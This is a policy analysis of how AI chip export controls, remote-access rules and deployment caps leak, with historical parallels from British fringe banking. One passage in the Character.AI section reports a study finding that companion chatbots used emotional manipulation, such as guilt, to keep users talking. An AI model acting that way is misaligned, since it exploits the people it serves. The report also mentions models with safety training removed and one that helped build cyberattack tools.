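Smuggling seems to have grown as the legal supply shrank. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, and that their computing power tripled because the chips were newer. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025, just after the H20 restriction. A rule that closes one channel can therefore look more effective than it is if officials watch only that channel.

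### Rented chips

Chinese developers got more computing power by renting chips abroad than by smuggling them, and renting was generally legal as officials then applied the rules. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips while sales to China collapsed. Data centres there could buy the chips freely and rent them to Chinese customers.

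*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, gives examples of Chinese companies using computing power abroad. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 35,000 H100s, through a Japanese provider. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their latest language models in South-East Asia, where many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

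Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese firms rent from cloud companies, because the companies do not publish it. ChinaTalk estimated the total at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million, by adding up known projects and allowing for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives outer limits of 670,000 and 9 million. According to the paper, the lower figure is more likely because the upper one is far above anything reported.

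Most of the rented chips that researchers can trace are in Johor. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026, finds from Epoch AI's data centre records that three Johor sites have about 94% of the overseas computing power at locations linked to Chinese tenants. Sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October. Johor's boom therefore had two regulatory causes, Singapore's pause on new data centres and the American export controls that sent Chinese customers there.

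ChinaTalk's supply count, made in April 2026, gives the following breakdown in H100-equivalents.

| Channel | Where the chips are | Central estimate | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | China | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled imports | China | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented chips | Other countries, mainly in South-East Asia | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
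| Total | | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The rented chips appear only in the fourth row. A comparison between countries would count them twice if it included them in both China's total and the host country's. Epoch AI describes smuggled chips as a third of China's computing power, while the table shows 16%, because Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of China's total and has a higher figure for smuggling. Using Epoch AI's smuggling figure of 660,000 in the table would raise the total to about 3 million and the smuggled share to 22%.

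The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tests the total by estimating how much computing China's AI industry needs. It finds that the industry's work requires at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, which also gives a total of 2.8 million. The match is weak evidence because the result depends on the assumed share. The total would be 1.9 million if 30% were in use and 5.6 million if 10% were.

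More recent figures are higher. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated in October that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them rented. It expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million rented. ChinaTalk's November article, which also uses a new model, puts the rented share at about a fifth.

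A chip's usefulness depends on its location as well as its speed. Smuggled chips may be hard to combine into very large clusters because Nvidia will not service them. Chinese developers can also rent distant chips, and the distance matters little for training. Alibaba and ByteDance were apparently training large models this way, although ChinaTalk doubted in April that Chinese developers could. ChinaTalk now estimates that rented clusters supply about a third of the computing power that China can use to train its most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

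### Why there is no exact leakage rate

The leakage rate is the amount of smuggled and rented chips divided by the amount the controls took away. It can't be calculated because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls. By the April figures, smuggled and rented chips made up 52% of China's total, but that share is not a leakage rate.

Chinese firms legally bought 460,000 H100-equivalents from American companies and got about 1.48 million more through smuggling and renting. If they would have bought 3 million without the controls, the controls reduced their legal purchases by 2.54 million, and smuggling and renting made up 58% of that loss. If they would have bought 6 million, the loss was 5.54 million, and they made up only 27%. Both figures for unrestricted purchases seem plausible, given that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in total.

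The amount they recovered is also uncertain. Some Chinese companies would have rented computing power abroad anyway to serve foreign customers, and that part is not leakage. Chinese chip makers would still have sold some chips without the controls, but probably fewer. If the controls caused half of their output, the recovered share in the first case would rise from 58% to 76%. Some of the shortfall is due to China's own limits on H20 imports rather than to American policy.

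### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS made the rule public in mid-November, and it took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS, which has to enforce the rule, may therefore be less committed to it than the agencies that wrote it.

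BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) places the first duty on hardware suppliers. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows they will go to a foreign data centre that gives a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary, because the rule also covers subsidiaries that Chinese companies own. It also cannot use an independent go-between if the supplier knows who the real customer is.

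A large amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 750 H100s, according to a calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A cluster of that size draws about 1 megawatt and would take more than a year to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover many companies that only run models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system published in January 2025 that never took effect, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

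BIS adds up the computing power that restricted customers receive across "linked data centres", meaning separate sites that work as one system. Otherwise, a provider could divide a large cluster among several buildings and stay under the threshold in each. Small rentals from unconnected providers may still fall outside the rule. These would not help much with a large training run, but a customer could run a finished model on them.

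The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier "knows" about a restricted use if it is aware of a high probability of one. If a data centre's operator will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt.

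The rule also requires a licence for any advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion from those countries too high. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report each month what they shipped. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, and could shift some of the South-East Asian market to them.

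Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. BIS will decide case by case and has not published the factors it will consider.

Under one exception, no licence is needed for systems that only recommend products or content, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. ChinaTalk notes that DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance. If BIS accepted that most of the computing done for that company was for recommendations, a large part of China's rented computing power could escape the rule. The exception doesn't cover systems that generate content, but enforcing that limit would require checking what the chips were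 doing.

The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies can still rent chips there. Selling chips to an American company within the United States is not an export, so BIS has little power over what the buyer does with them. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones. Until now, Chinese firms seem to have preferred foreign sites, probably because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

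### The dispute over legal authority

Lawyers disagree about how much of the rule BIS had the power to make, even where it applies outside the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise cloud companies that selling computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also asked Congress for new powers, which suggests it doubted its existing powers were enough.

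The Remote Access Security Act would provide those powers. It would treat remote use of a chip as an export and cover data centres abroad and in the United States. The House passed a first version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version, which has not become law either.

BIS now calls the rule a "logical extension" of earlier controls. Its October 2023 rule already required a licence for chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS argues that this can include chips whose computing power goes to China. National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule never said so, and that companies built an industry on the opposite understanding. If BIS is right, some rentals that companies treated as legal violated the 2023 rule.

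BIS has long set conditions on how foreign buyers may use exported goods, so its legal case is stronger if the rule sets such a condition for chips than if it amounts to regulating a service that a Malaysian company sells to a Chinese one. A court could accept limits on how buyers use chips but reject regulation of the service. The rule would then apply to new chips but not to those already installed.

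### First effects

Suppliers reacted before BIS had decided any cases. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipments to customers in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Sözcü's *Nvidia'dan kriz yaratacak hamle*. One cloud executive complained that nobody had explained how to apply for a licence, although the 90 days had already begun.

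Lenders also became cautious. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, cites a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion for data centres serving Chinese companies were delayed, faced extra reviews or lacked lenders. No borrower had reported a cancellation.

Chinese developers expect the loss of overseas computing power to hinder their work. Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said its next model would take longer to train. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad. Lin, drawing on a Reuters report, cites a person familiar with Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, who said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Another developer, Zhipu,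 was already late with a model due in November, so the rule cannot explain all of that delay.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are already shifting part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and rented computing to Chinese alternatives, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026). Some Chinese companies had begun renting in Europe before the rule. The worldwide threshold covers those rentals, but the stricter requirement for the five countries does not.

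These are reactions to a rule less than three weeks old, and much of the disruption may come from uncertainty about licences. If BIS approved most applications, shipments and loans would resume. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes a choice between strictly enforcing the controls and using them to bargain with China, and predicts something in between.

In ChinaTalk's model, if enforcement of the rule stops another 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power, the growth of China's frontier computing power is delayed by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half of the rented computing power would therefore delay it by five or six months. The delay in Chinese models' capabilities would probably be shorter, since developers can copy some of the leaders' progress.

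### Heavy leakage and a large gap

Critics are right that the controls leaked heavily. Smuggled and rented chips made up about half of China's computing power in ChinaTalk's April count. They were also among the best chips China had. One analysis cited by ChinaTalk found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers, and Chinese firms could only rent or smuggle those chips. The largest channel stayed open for four years, though officials knew about it for much of that time.

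Defenders of the controls can reply that China is still far behind. The same smuggled and rented chips were only about 7% of the world's computing power. If the United States has about 72% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, it has around five times as much computing power as China, even counting everything China rents. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress puts the American advantage at about 16 times for training alone.

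China has not been able to close the gap with its own factories. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce total computing power equal to about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures are generous because they assume that Huawei makes twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimates, then more than doubles its output in 2026. Separate controls on chip-making equipment and a shortage of advanced memory limit Huawei's output. Huawei has brought its next training chip forward to early 2027, but it would still need to make enough of them.

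Both sides are right about the quantities, but the controls are harder to defend because the gap in computing power has not produced an equally large gap in AI models. China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This does not prove the controls failed, since Chinese models might have drawn level without them. But it suggests that even if few chips leak, a cap could delay others by much less than the chip count implies, at least while the leaders keep producing models that others can learn from.

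A domestic cap would also be easier to evade than the size of the gap suggests. China stayed behind because it could neither buy enough advanced chips nor make them. If the United States capped its own developers and left chip exports alone, developers in Europe, Japan or the Gulf would face no such shortage.

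## How limits on AI services fare against foreign providers and downloadable models

A deployment cap can be evaded faster than a compute cap, because users can individually switch to a foreign chatbot even if their current provider obeys the law. A foreign service with spare capacity can take them on within minutes, without building anything in their country. To evade a compute cap, the developer has to move, which can take longer. Chinese developers, for example, could not rent large numbers of chips in Johor until somebody had built data centres there.

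Users can therefore get around a deployment cap quickly, but some will decide that replacing the service isn't worth the trouble. Employers make that decision for many people at work.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, was collecting and processing personal data illegally. ChatGPT was inaccessible in Italy from the next day until April 28, when OpenAI met the authority's demands, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). Economists could use the ban as a natural experiment because it was sudden and neighbouring countries kept their access.

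Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) were the first to do so, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Their main measure was releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% published a release on a typical day. In the first two working days of the ban, that figure fell by 1.2 percentage points in Italy relative to the other two countries, a drop of about half. The difference was not significant over the next three working days.

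Releases are rare, so the halving is a small drop in absolute terms. Broader measures of the same programmers' output did not change significantly, and neither did releases by programmers who listed no organisation.

Many Italians looked for a way around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches for VPNs, which route a connection through another country, rose by 52 points on an index from 0 to 100. Use of a hard-to-block version of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, was about 9% higher that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that output recovered because programmers had regained access to ChatGPT. That is plausible, but they could not observe who was using ChatGPT.

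*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) replaces the first version of the study and weakens its result. It adds Spain, raises the number of programmers to more than 36,000 and compares the four working days before the ban with the four after. It found no significant effect on overall output. Italَian programmers became about a third less likely to close an "issue", such as a bug report, on a given day, although this result is weaker after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban. ChatGPT's code at the time contained many errors, and beginners may have spent more time finding them than ChatGPT saved them.

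Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for almost four months and found that the ban reduced output by 6.4%, and by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users. They found similar effects in the first week alone, so the longer period doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The two studies also used different comparison countries and defined output and experience differently, so it is hard to tell which is right about beginners. If output did stay lower for a month, many programmers probably never got around the ban.

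There was also little sign that they switched to another tool. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, remained available in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in other projects. The difference is well within statistical error, though it is in the direction that switching to Copilot would produce.

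Italians had few other chatbots to choose from during the ban. Google's Bard did not reach the EU until July 2023, and Anthropic's Claude arrived in May 2024. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe both as accessible during the ban, but Bard was at first open only to users in the United States and Britain. A similar ban today would leave users dozens of alternatives, so the Italian case probably understates how many would switch.

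Finance offers better evidence that the ban stopped some people. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, used software that detects AI-written text and found that financial analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The drop was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI writing. Many employers forbid VPNs on work devices, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note, so an analyst at a bank had fewer ways around the ban than a hobbyist at home.

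### Where users go when a service closes

On February 17, 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator announced that it had suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's chatbot app. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked, as GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* reported that day. About 1.2 million Koreans had used DeepSeek on their phones in the fourth week of January, according to PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*. ChatGPT was already more popular there when the restriction began.

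Before the suspension, daily installations of DeepSeek had already fallen from 171,257 on January 28 to 20,452 on February 4, amid official warnings about security, according to Bloomingbit, a Korean news site. Some of that fall was probably due to the novelty wearing off.

Korean press reports said DeepSeek's troubles drove users to ChatGPT. The Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads* reports that ChatGPT had 760,766 daily users in Korea on the day before the suspension and 855,979 two days later. But the earlier day was a Sunday, when fewer people are at work or school. ChatGPT's weekly users in Korea rose from around 1.5 million at the start of the year to 2.1 million by mid-February. Worldwide, they rose at a fairly similar rate, from 300 million in December to 400 million in February, so ChatGPT might have grown almost as much in Korea without the suspension.

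How users respond to a ban on one provider is weak evidence of how they would respond to a cap on a whole type of service, because users of a banned provider can lawfully switch to another. Switching is riskier when the main alternatives are less careful providers.

That happened to some extent after Character.AI, an American company whose chatbots play invented characters, stopped serving minors. Its website had about 184 million visits a month (Jones, *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*). In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25 (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*, 2025). It was responding to lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers, but the effect on those users was much like that of a legal cap.

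The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found small developers advertising to these users on Reddit, where teenagers were asking for alternatives. Dennis Colley, whose HereHaven opened in January, said he was trying to profit from people leaving Character.AI: "You'd be stupid not to, right?" He described his core users as roughly 16 to 25. Another developer, Minh Luong, said that OpenCharacter gained its first 10,000 users from a few Reddit posts and some paid TikTok promotion, and that it now has 100,000. It is unclear how many of them came because of the age limit.

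Many of these services check age with only a tickbox, and some developers can read their users' private chats. OpenCharacter also let people connect models with their safety training removed. But Character.AI was not very safe either. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School studied 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps, including Character.AI, and found that 37.4% of the chatbots' replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, to keep the user talking.

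Nobody has measured what share of the teenagers switched to other services. If a tenth of their lost chat time moved to the small apps, an hour there would have to be ten times as harmful as an hour on Character.AI to cancel the benefit. If half of it moved, an hour there would have to be only twice as harmful. OpenCharacter has 100,000 users compared with Character.AI's millions, but there are dozens of such apps, and some teenagers probably moved to large uncensored services instead.

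Social media offers better measurements of a similar process. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) summarises several studies of what happened after Reddit closed or restricted abusive forums. When members of two of them, The_Donald and Incels, moved to dedicated websites, fewer people took part, so the leakage rate, in the sense used for carbon leakage, was below 1. But some of the content became more extreme, so the activity outside Reddit may have become more harmful.

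Reddit has also "quarantined" some forums, a milder restriction that leaves them open. This greatly reduced the number of new members but barely changed how existing members behaved. South Korea's suspension of new DeepSeek downloads was similar, so it probably worked better on people who had not yet tried DeepSeek than on those who already used it.

The same paper separates explicit discussion of moving to a rival site from other mentions of it, because mentioning the site does not show that anyone moved there. Similarly, requests for alternatives in the Reddit threads about Character.AI do not show that users switched permanently, since a teenager who asks for an alternative may try one for an evening and give up.

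### Models that nobody can withdraw

OpenAI could switch ChatGPT off for a country, but a developer that has published an open-weight model cannot withdraw it, because the files are already on other people's computers. A government can forbid domestic companies to offer the model and try to stop new releases, but it cannot recall existing copies.

How much this weakens a cap depends on how good the open models are. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 they trailed the best closed models, which users can reach only through the provider, by an average of four months. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests, and the gap on that index was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

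Other measurements give longer lags. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. A user who lost the best closed model and switched to an open one would therefore be four to ten months behind.

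In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. If open models lag by six or seven months, they would reach the same level in October or November. A cap on the closed models would have given software companies about half a year to fix vulnerabilities before anyone could download an equally capable model.

Open models may also refuse fewer dangerous requests. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 would help build tools for cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American comparison models. People who run a model themselves can retrain it to refuse less.

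A threshold based on training compute would miss some of these models. The superintelligence bill's threshold starts at 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, released five months earlier, scores 150, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the bill's initial threshold, American companies could still offer Kimi K2.5 but could not retrain GPT-5.

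Running a leading open model at home is harder than downloading it. Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. The chipmaker AMD describes running it on a server with eight of its MI355X chips, which together have about 2.5 terabytes of memory. A good gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes, so it would take about 50 of them just to hold the model.

Most people would use large downloadable models through somebody else's server. Fireworks and Together, two American companies, have sold access to Chinese open models. A deployment cap could stop them from doing so, but it couldn't stop a host in a country without a cap. Smaller models can run on home computers, and in August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models overall.

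The table compares the main ways around a cap.

| Route | What the user needs | Lag behind the best closed models | Who is least able to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blocked service, reached through another country | A VPN | None | People on managed work devices |
| An open model on a foreign host | An internet connection and perhaps a payment card | About 4–10 months | Organisations that must keep data at home |
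| An open model on the user's own server | Eight data-centre chips and staff to run them | About 4–10 months | Individuals and small firms |
| A smaller open model at home | A good graphics card | Up to about a year | People who only have a phone |

Large companies could afford all of these routes, but they have lawyers, auditors and a lot to lose. A cap is therefore most likely to stop institutions such as banks, hospitals and public bodies, along with casual users who do not care enough to look for a substitute. It is least likely to stop a skilled person with a strong motive, such as someone preparing a cyberattack. If the most harmful users are the most likely to switch, a cap could end most use of a service but prevent a much smaller share of the harm.

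The White House's current voluntary reviews have a similar gap. They cover certain closed models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### When a large market makes foreign firms comply

Supporters of national rules can point out that foreign companies often obey them to keep their customers. OpenAI complied in Italy within a month. It had to refund paying subscribers there, and other European regulators were considering action.

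Some companies have delayed or changed products for the whole EU. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones in 2024, citing EU competition law, and released them in spring 2025. Meta postponed its AI assistant after Irish regulators objected to its plans for users' data, then launched a version with fewer features in March 2025. In January 2026, X restricted how its chatbot Grok could edit photographs of real people, after regulators in Europe and elsewhere objected to sexualised images. Many governments complained about Grok at once, so the European market's influence on X's decision is hard to judge.

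Meta went further with Llama 4, an open-weight model from April 2025. Its terms barred people and companies based in the EU from using the model directly, though they could use products built on it. Withholding a product is a disappointing result for a law meant to make products safer, but it counts as success for a deployment cap, provided that users do not find a substitute. However, Llama 4's terms were only a legal promise, and nothing in the downloaded files could check where a user was based.

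DeepSeek's behaviour suggests that the size of a market is not enough to make a foreign provider follow local law. In January 2025 it told the Italian data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea has fewer people than Italy, but DeepSeek appointed legal representatives there and promised to follow local law, according to Techweez's *South Korea suspends downloads of Chinese AI app DeepSeek* (2025). Its app returned to Korean app stores in April.

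Companies also have to weigh the cost of running a different product in each market. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage, where companies exploit differences between countries' rules, and fragmentation, where those differences split the market. He expects some countries with similar interests to agree on common rules, though he also expects national rivalry to make agreement harder. Together, those countries could deny a company access to more customers than any one of them could.

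A government has most influence over a foreign provider that earns money from its residents. It could order banks and card companies to cut off that income without any help from the provider's home country. Such an order would do little to the smallest services, such as Seewa, a companion app that Noé Campo runs from his flat in Paris. He told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it earned about $100 a month from nearly 400 users. A payment block could still keep such an app from growing, because somebody has to pay for the computing power, but it would be less effective if users could bring their own models, as OpenCharacter allowed.

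Governments can also act through app stores, because Apple and Google do too much business in most countries to ignore an order. Removing an app keeps it from people who would have found it by browsing the store, but a service that runs in a web browser does not need a store. The small companion services found many of their users through Reddit and Discord, a chat platform.

Developers of open-weight models are harder to influence in this way. Moonshot and its Chinese competitors also sell access to their models, so a country with a large market could threaten those sales. But the threat only works before a release. Once the files are public, people will still have the model even if the developer leaves the market, pays a fine or apologises.

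## How lenders outside the rules came to be rescued with public support

If enough activity moves to providers outside a cap, the government may have to cover their losses when they fail, even though it never regulated them. This has happened several times in finance, after limits on banks helped less regulated competitors grow.

### What an unwritten guarantee is worth

A public backstop is public money, or a public promise, that covers losses private parties cannot or will not bear. Deposit insurance is a backstop that governments write into law. An implicit guarantee is a widespread belief that a government or parent firm would cover a firm's losses, even though no contract or law says so. Such guarantees are hard to detect and measure, according to *The Risk of Implicit Guarantees* in the Review of Finance.

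They still affect prices, because lenders accept less interest from a firm they expect somebody to rescue. The yearly value of the guarantee, as a share of the firm's debt, is roughly

chance of rescue × chance of default × share lost in default.

Suppose a firm has a 4% chance of defaulting in a given year, and its lenders would then lose half their money. Their expected loss is 2% a year, so they charge that much extra interest. If they see a 50% chance that the government would repay them in full, their expected loss falls to 1%, and so does the extra interest. This implicit guarantee saves the firm $10 million a year on $1 billion of debt, even if no official has promised anything.

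Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to check what a firm does with their money, and the firm can grow faster because it borrows cheaply. Regulated banks pay for their protection through insurance premiums and capital requirements, but a firm outside the regulatory perimeter pays nothing for an implicit guarantee. The guarantee therefore subsidises moving business outside the perimeter and can raise the leakage rate.

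### Britain's fringe banks

In the late 1960s the Bank of England limited how much each bank could lend to private borrowers, because the government wanted to restrain consumer spending and protect the balance of payments. The Bank later acknowledged, in *The secondary banking crisis and the Bank of England's support operations* (1978), that these strict ceilings had given firms outside them an opportunity to set up and expand. These firms, known as fringe or secondary banks, took deposits and made consumer loans at high interest rates, often secured on second mortgages. By the end of the decade they had made the ceilings noticeably less effective.

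Officials considered extending the ceilings to the fringe. The larger finance houses, which lent for purchases such as cars, had accepted the ceilings voluntarily in 1965, but other firms resisted. The Bank of England doubted it had the legal power to force these firms to comply, and thought treating them as banks would mislead the public.

A 1967 law let the Board of Trade, a government department, certify that a company was genuinely in the banking business, which exempted it from the rules on moneylenders. The department did not supervise the companies it certified, but the certificate misled the public by making them look like officially recognised banks.

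In September 1971 the Bank of England replaced the ceilings with a policy called Competition and Credit Control. The Bank expected the main banks to win back their customers and the fringe to shrink to insignificance, but the fringe grew faster. The Cambridge historian Duncan Needham writes in *The story of the secondary banking crisis 1973-1975* (The Property Chronicle, 2017) that lending to the property sector rose more than eightfold between 1970 and 1974, and that the secondary banks overtook the main banks as its principal lenders. One of them, Cedar Holdings, increased its yearly profit from £87,000 to £1.9 million in five years.

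The fringe banks borrowed most of their money for short periods from companies, big investors and other banks, at interest rates only modestly above those that ordinary banks paid. They lent much of it to property developers, whose projects took years. The main banks had more deposits than they could lend to good borrowers, so they lent some of them to the fringe banks, much as American banks later financed non-bank lenders after the leveraged lending guidance.

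Interest rates rose from 5% in early 1972 to 13% in November 1973. That month London and County Securities, a certified fringe bank, could not renew its deposits. Depositors began moving their money out of similar firms, mostly to the large high-street banks, known as clearing banks. The Bank of England feared that the panic would spread to recognised banks and damage confidence abroad.

The Bank of England and the clearing banks responded with the "lifeboat", a joint committee that first met on December 28, 1973. It lent the withdrawn deposits back to the firms that had lost them, at commercial interest rates. To qualify, a firm had to appear solvent, resemble a bank, hold significant deposits from the public and have no large institutional shareholder that ought to support it instead. The Bank of England took 10% of the risk on most loans, and the clearing banks shared the rest.

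By August 1974 the commitments had reached nearly £1.2 billion, about 40% of the clearing banks' capital and reserves, and those banks refused to commit more. The Bank of England provided the extra support alone, and the total peaked at £1.285 billion in March 1975. A minister's answer in Hansard (1978), the record of Parliament, shows that about half was still outstanding three years later.

The lifeboat was meant for solvent firms, but property prices collapsed in 1974 and some of the firms turned out to be insolvent. The clearing banks would not cover those losses. The Bank of England offered to take over the claims of the remaining independent depositors at its own expense, partly because it felt "a degree of moral responsibility" towards people who had left their money in after hearing about the support. The limited rescue had therefore created an implicit guarantee for depositors.

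Eight of the 26 firms in the lifeboat ended in receivership or liquidation. Before the crisis, depositors seem to have expected to get their money back at each renewal, without asking who would pay if the firms couldn't. The clearing banks and the Bank of England ended up paying. Needham cites an estimate that the rescue ultimately cost taxpayers £55 million, about 4% of the peak lending.

### Did the ceilings cause the crisis, or their removal?

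*Competition and Credit Control and the secondary banking crisis* (2023), a chapter in a history of bank regulation, blames the crisis on the 1971 reform, arguing that removing the ceilings released years of unmet demand for credit while the government was stimulating the economy and resisting higher interest rates. Manufacturers did not want to borrow much, so the money went into property and personal loans. The timing supports this, since the fringe banks did best after the ceilings were removed.

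But the ceilings had created much of the fringe. Needham's *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s* (2011) describes the reform as a response to ceilings that had already broken down. Needham blames much of the boom on the Bank of England's equations for predicting how much money people would want to hold, which proved badly wrong in 1972. From August 1972, after the reform, the Bank again discouraged the main banks from lending to property developers, which left more of that business to the fringe.

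The ceilings explain why Britain had so many unsupervised lenders by 1971, and the boom that followed explains why they had made so many bad loans by 1973. Keeping the ceilings might not have prevented the crisis, because with the same government stimulus, the borrowers that banks turned away would have gone to fringe lenders.

Lifting a limit may not bring activity back to regulated firms. When the corset ended in 1980, much of the diverted lending returned to the banks' books within weeks because the banks had arranged it themselves. But the fringe banks were separate companies with their own customers, and they had no reason to close when the ceilings ended.

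### Bank-sponsored conduits

Before the 2008 crisis, banks held long-term loans and securities through companies called conduits, which were covered by written guarantees from the start. Conduits financed themselves with asset-backed commercial paper, debt that came due within about 30 days. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) examined all conduits from 2001 to 2009. The conduits' outstanding commercial paper doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

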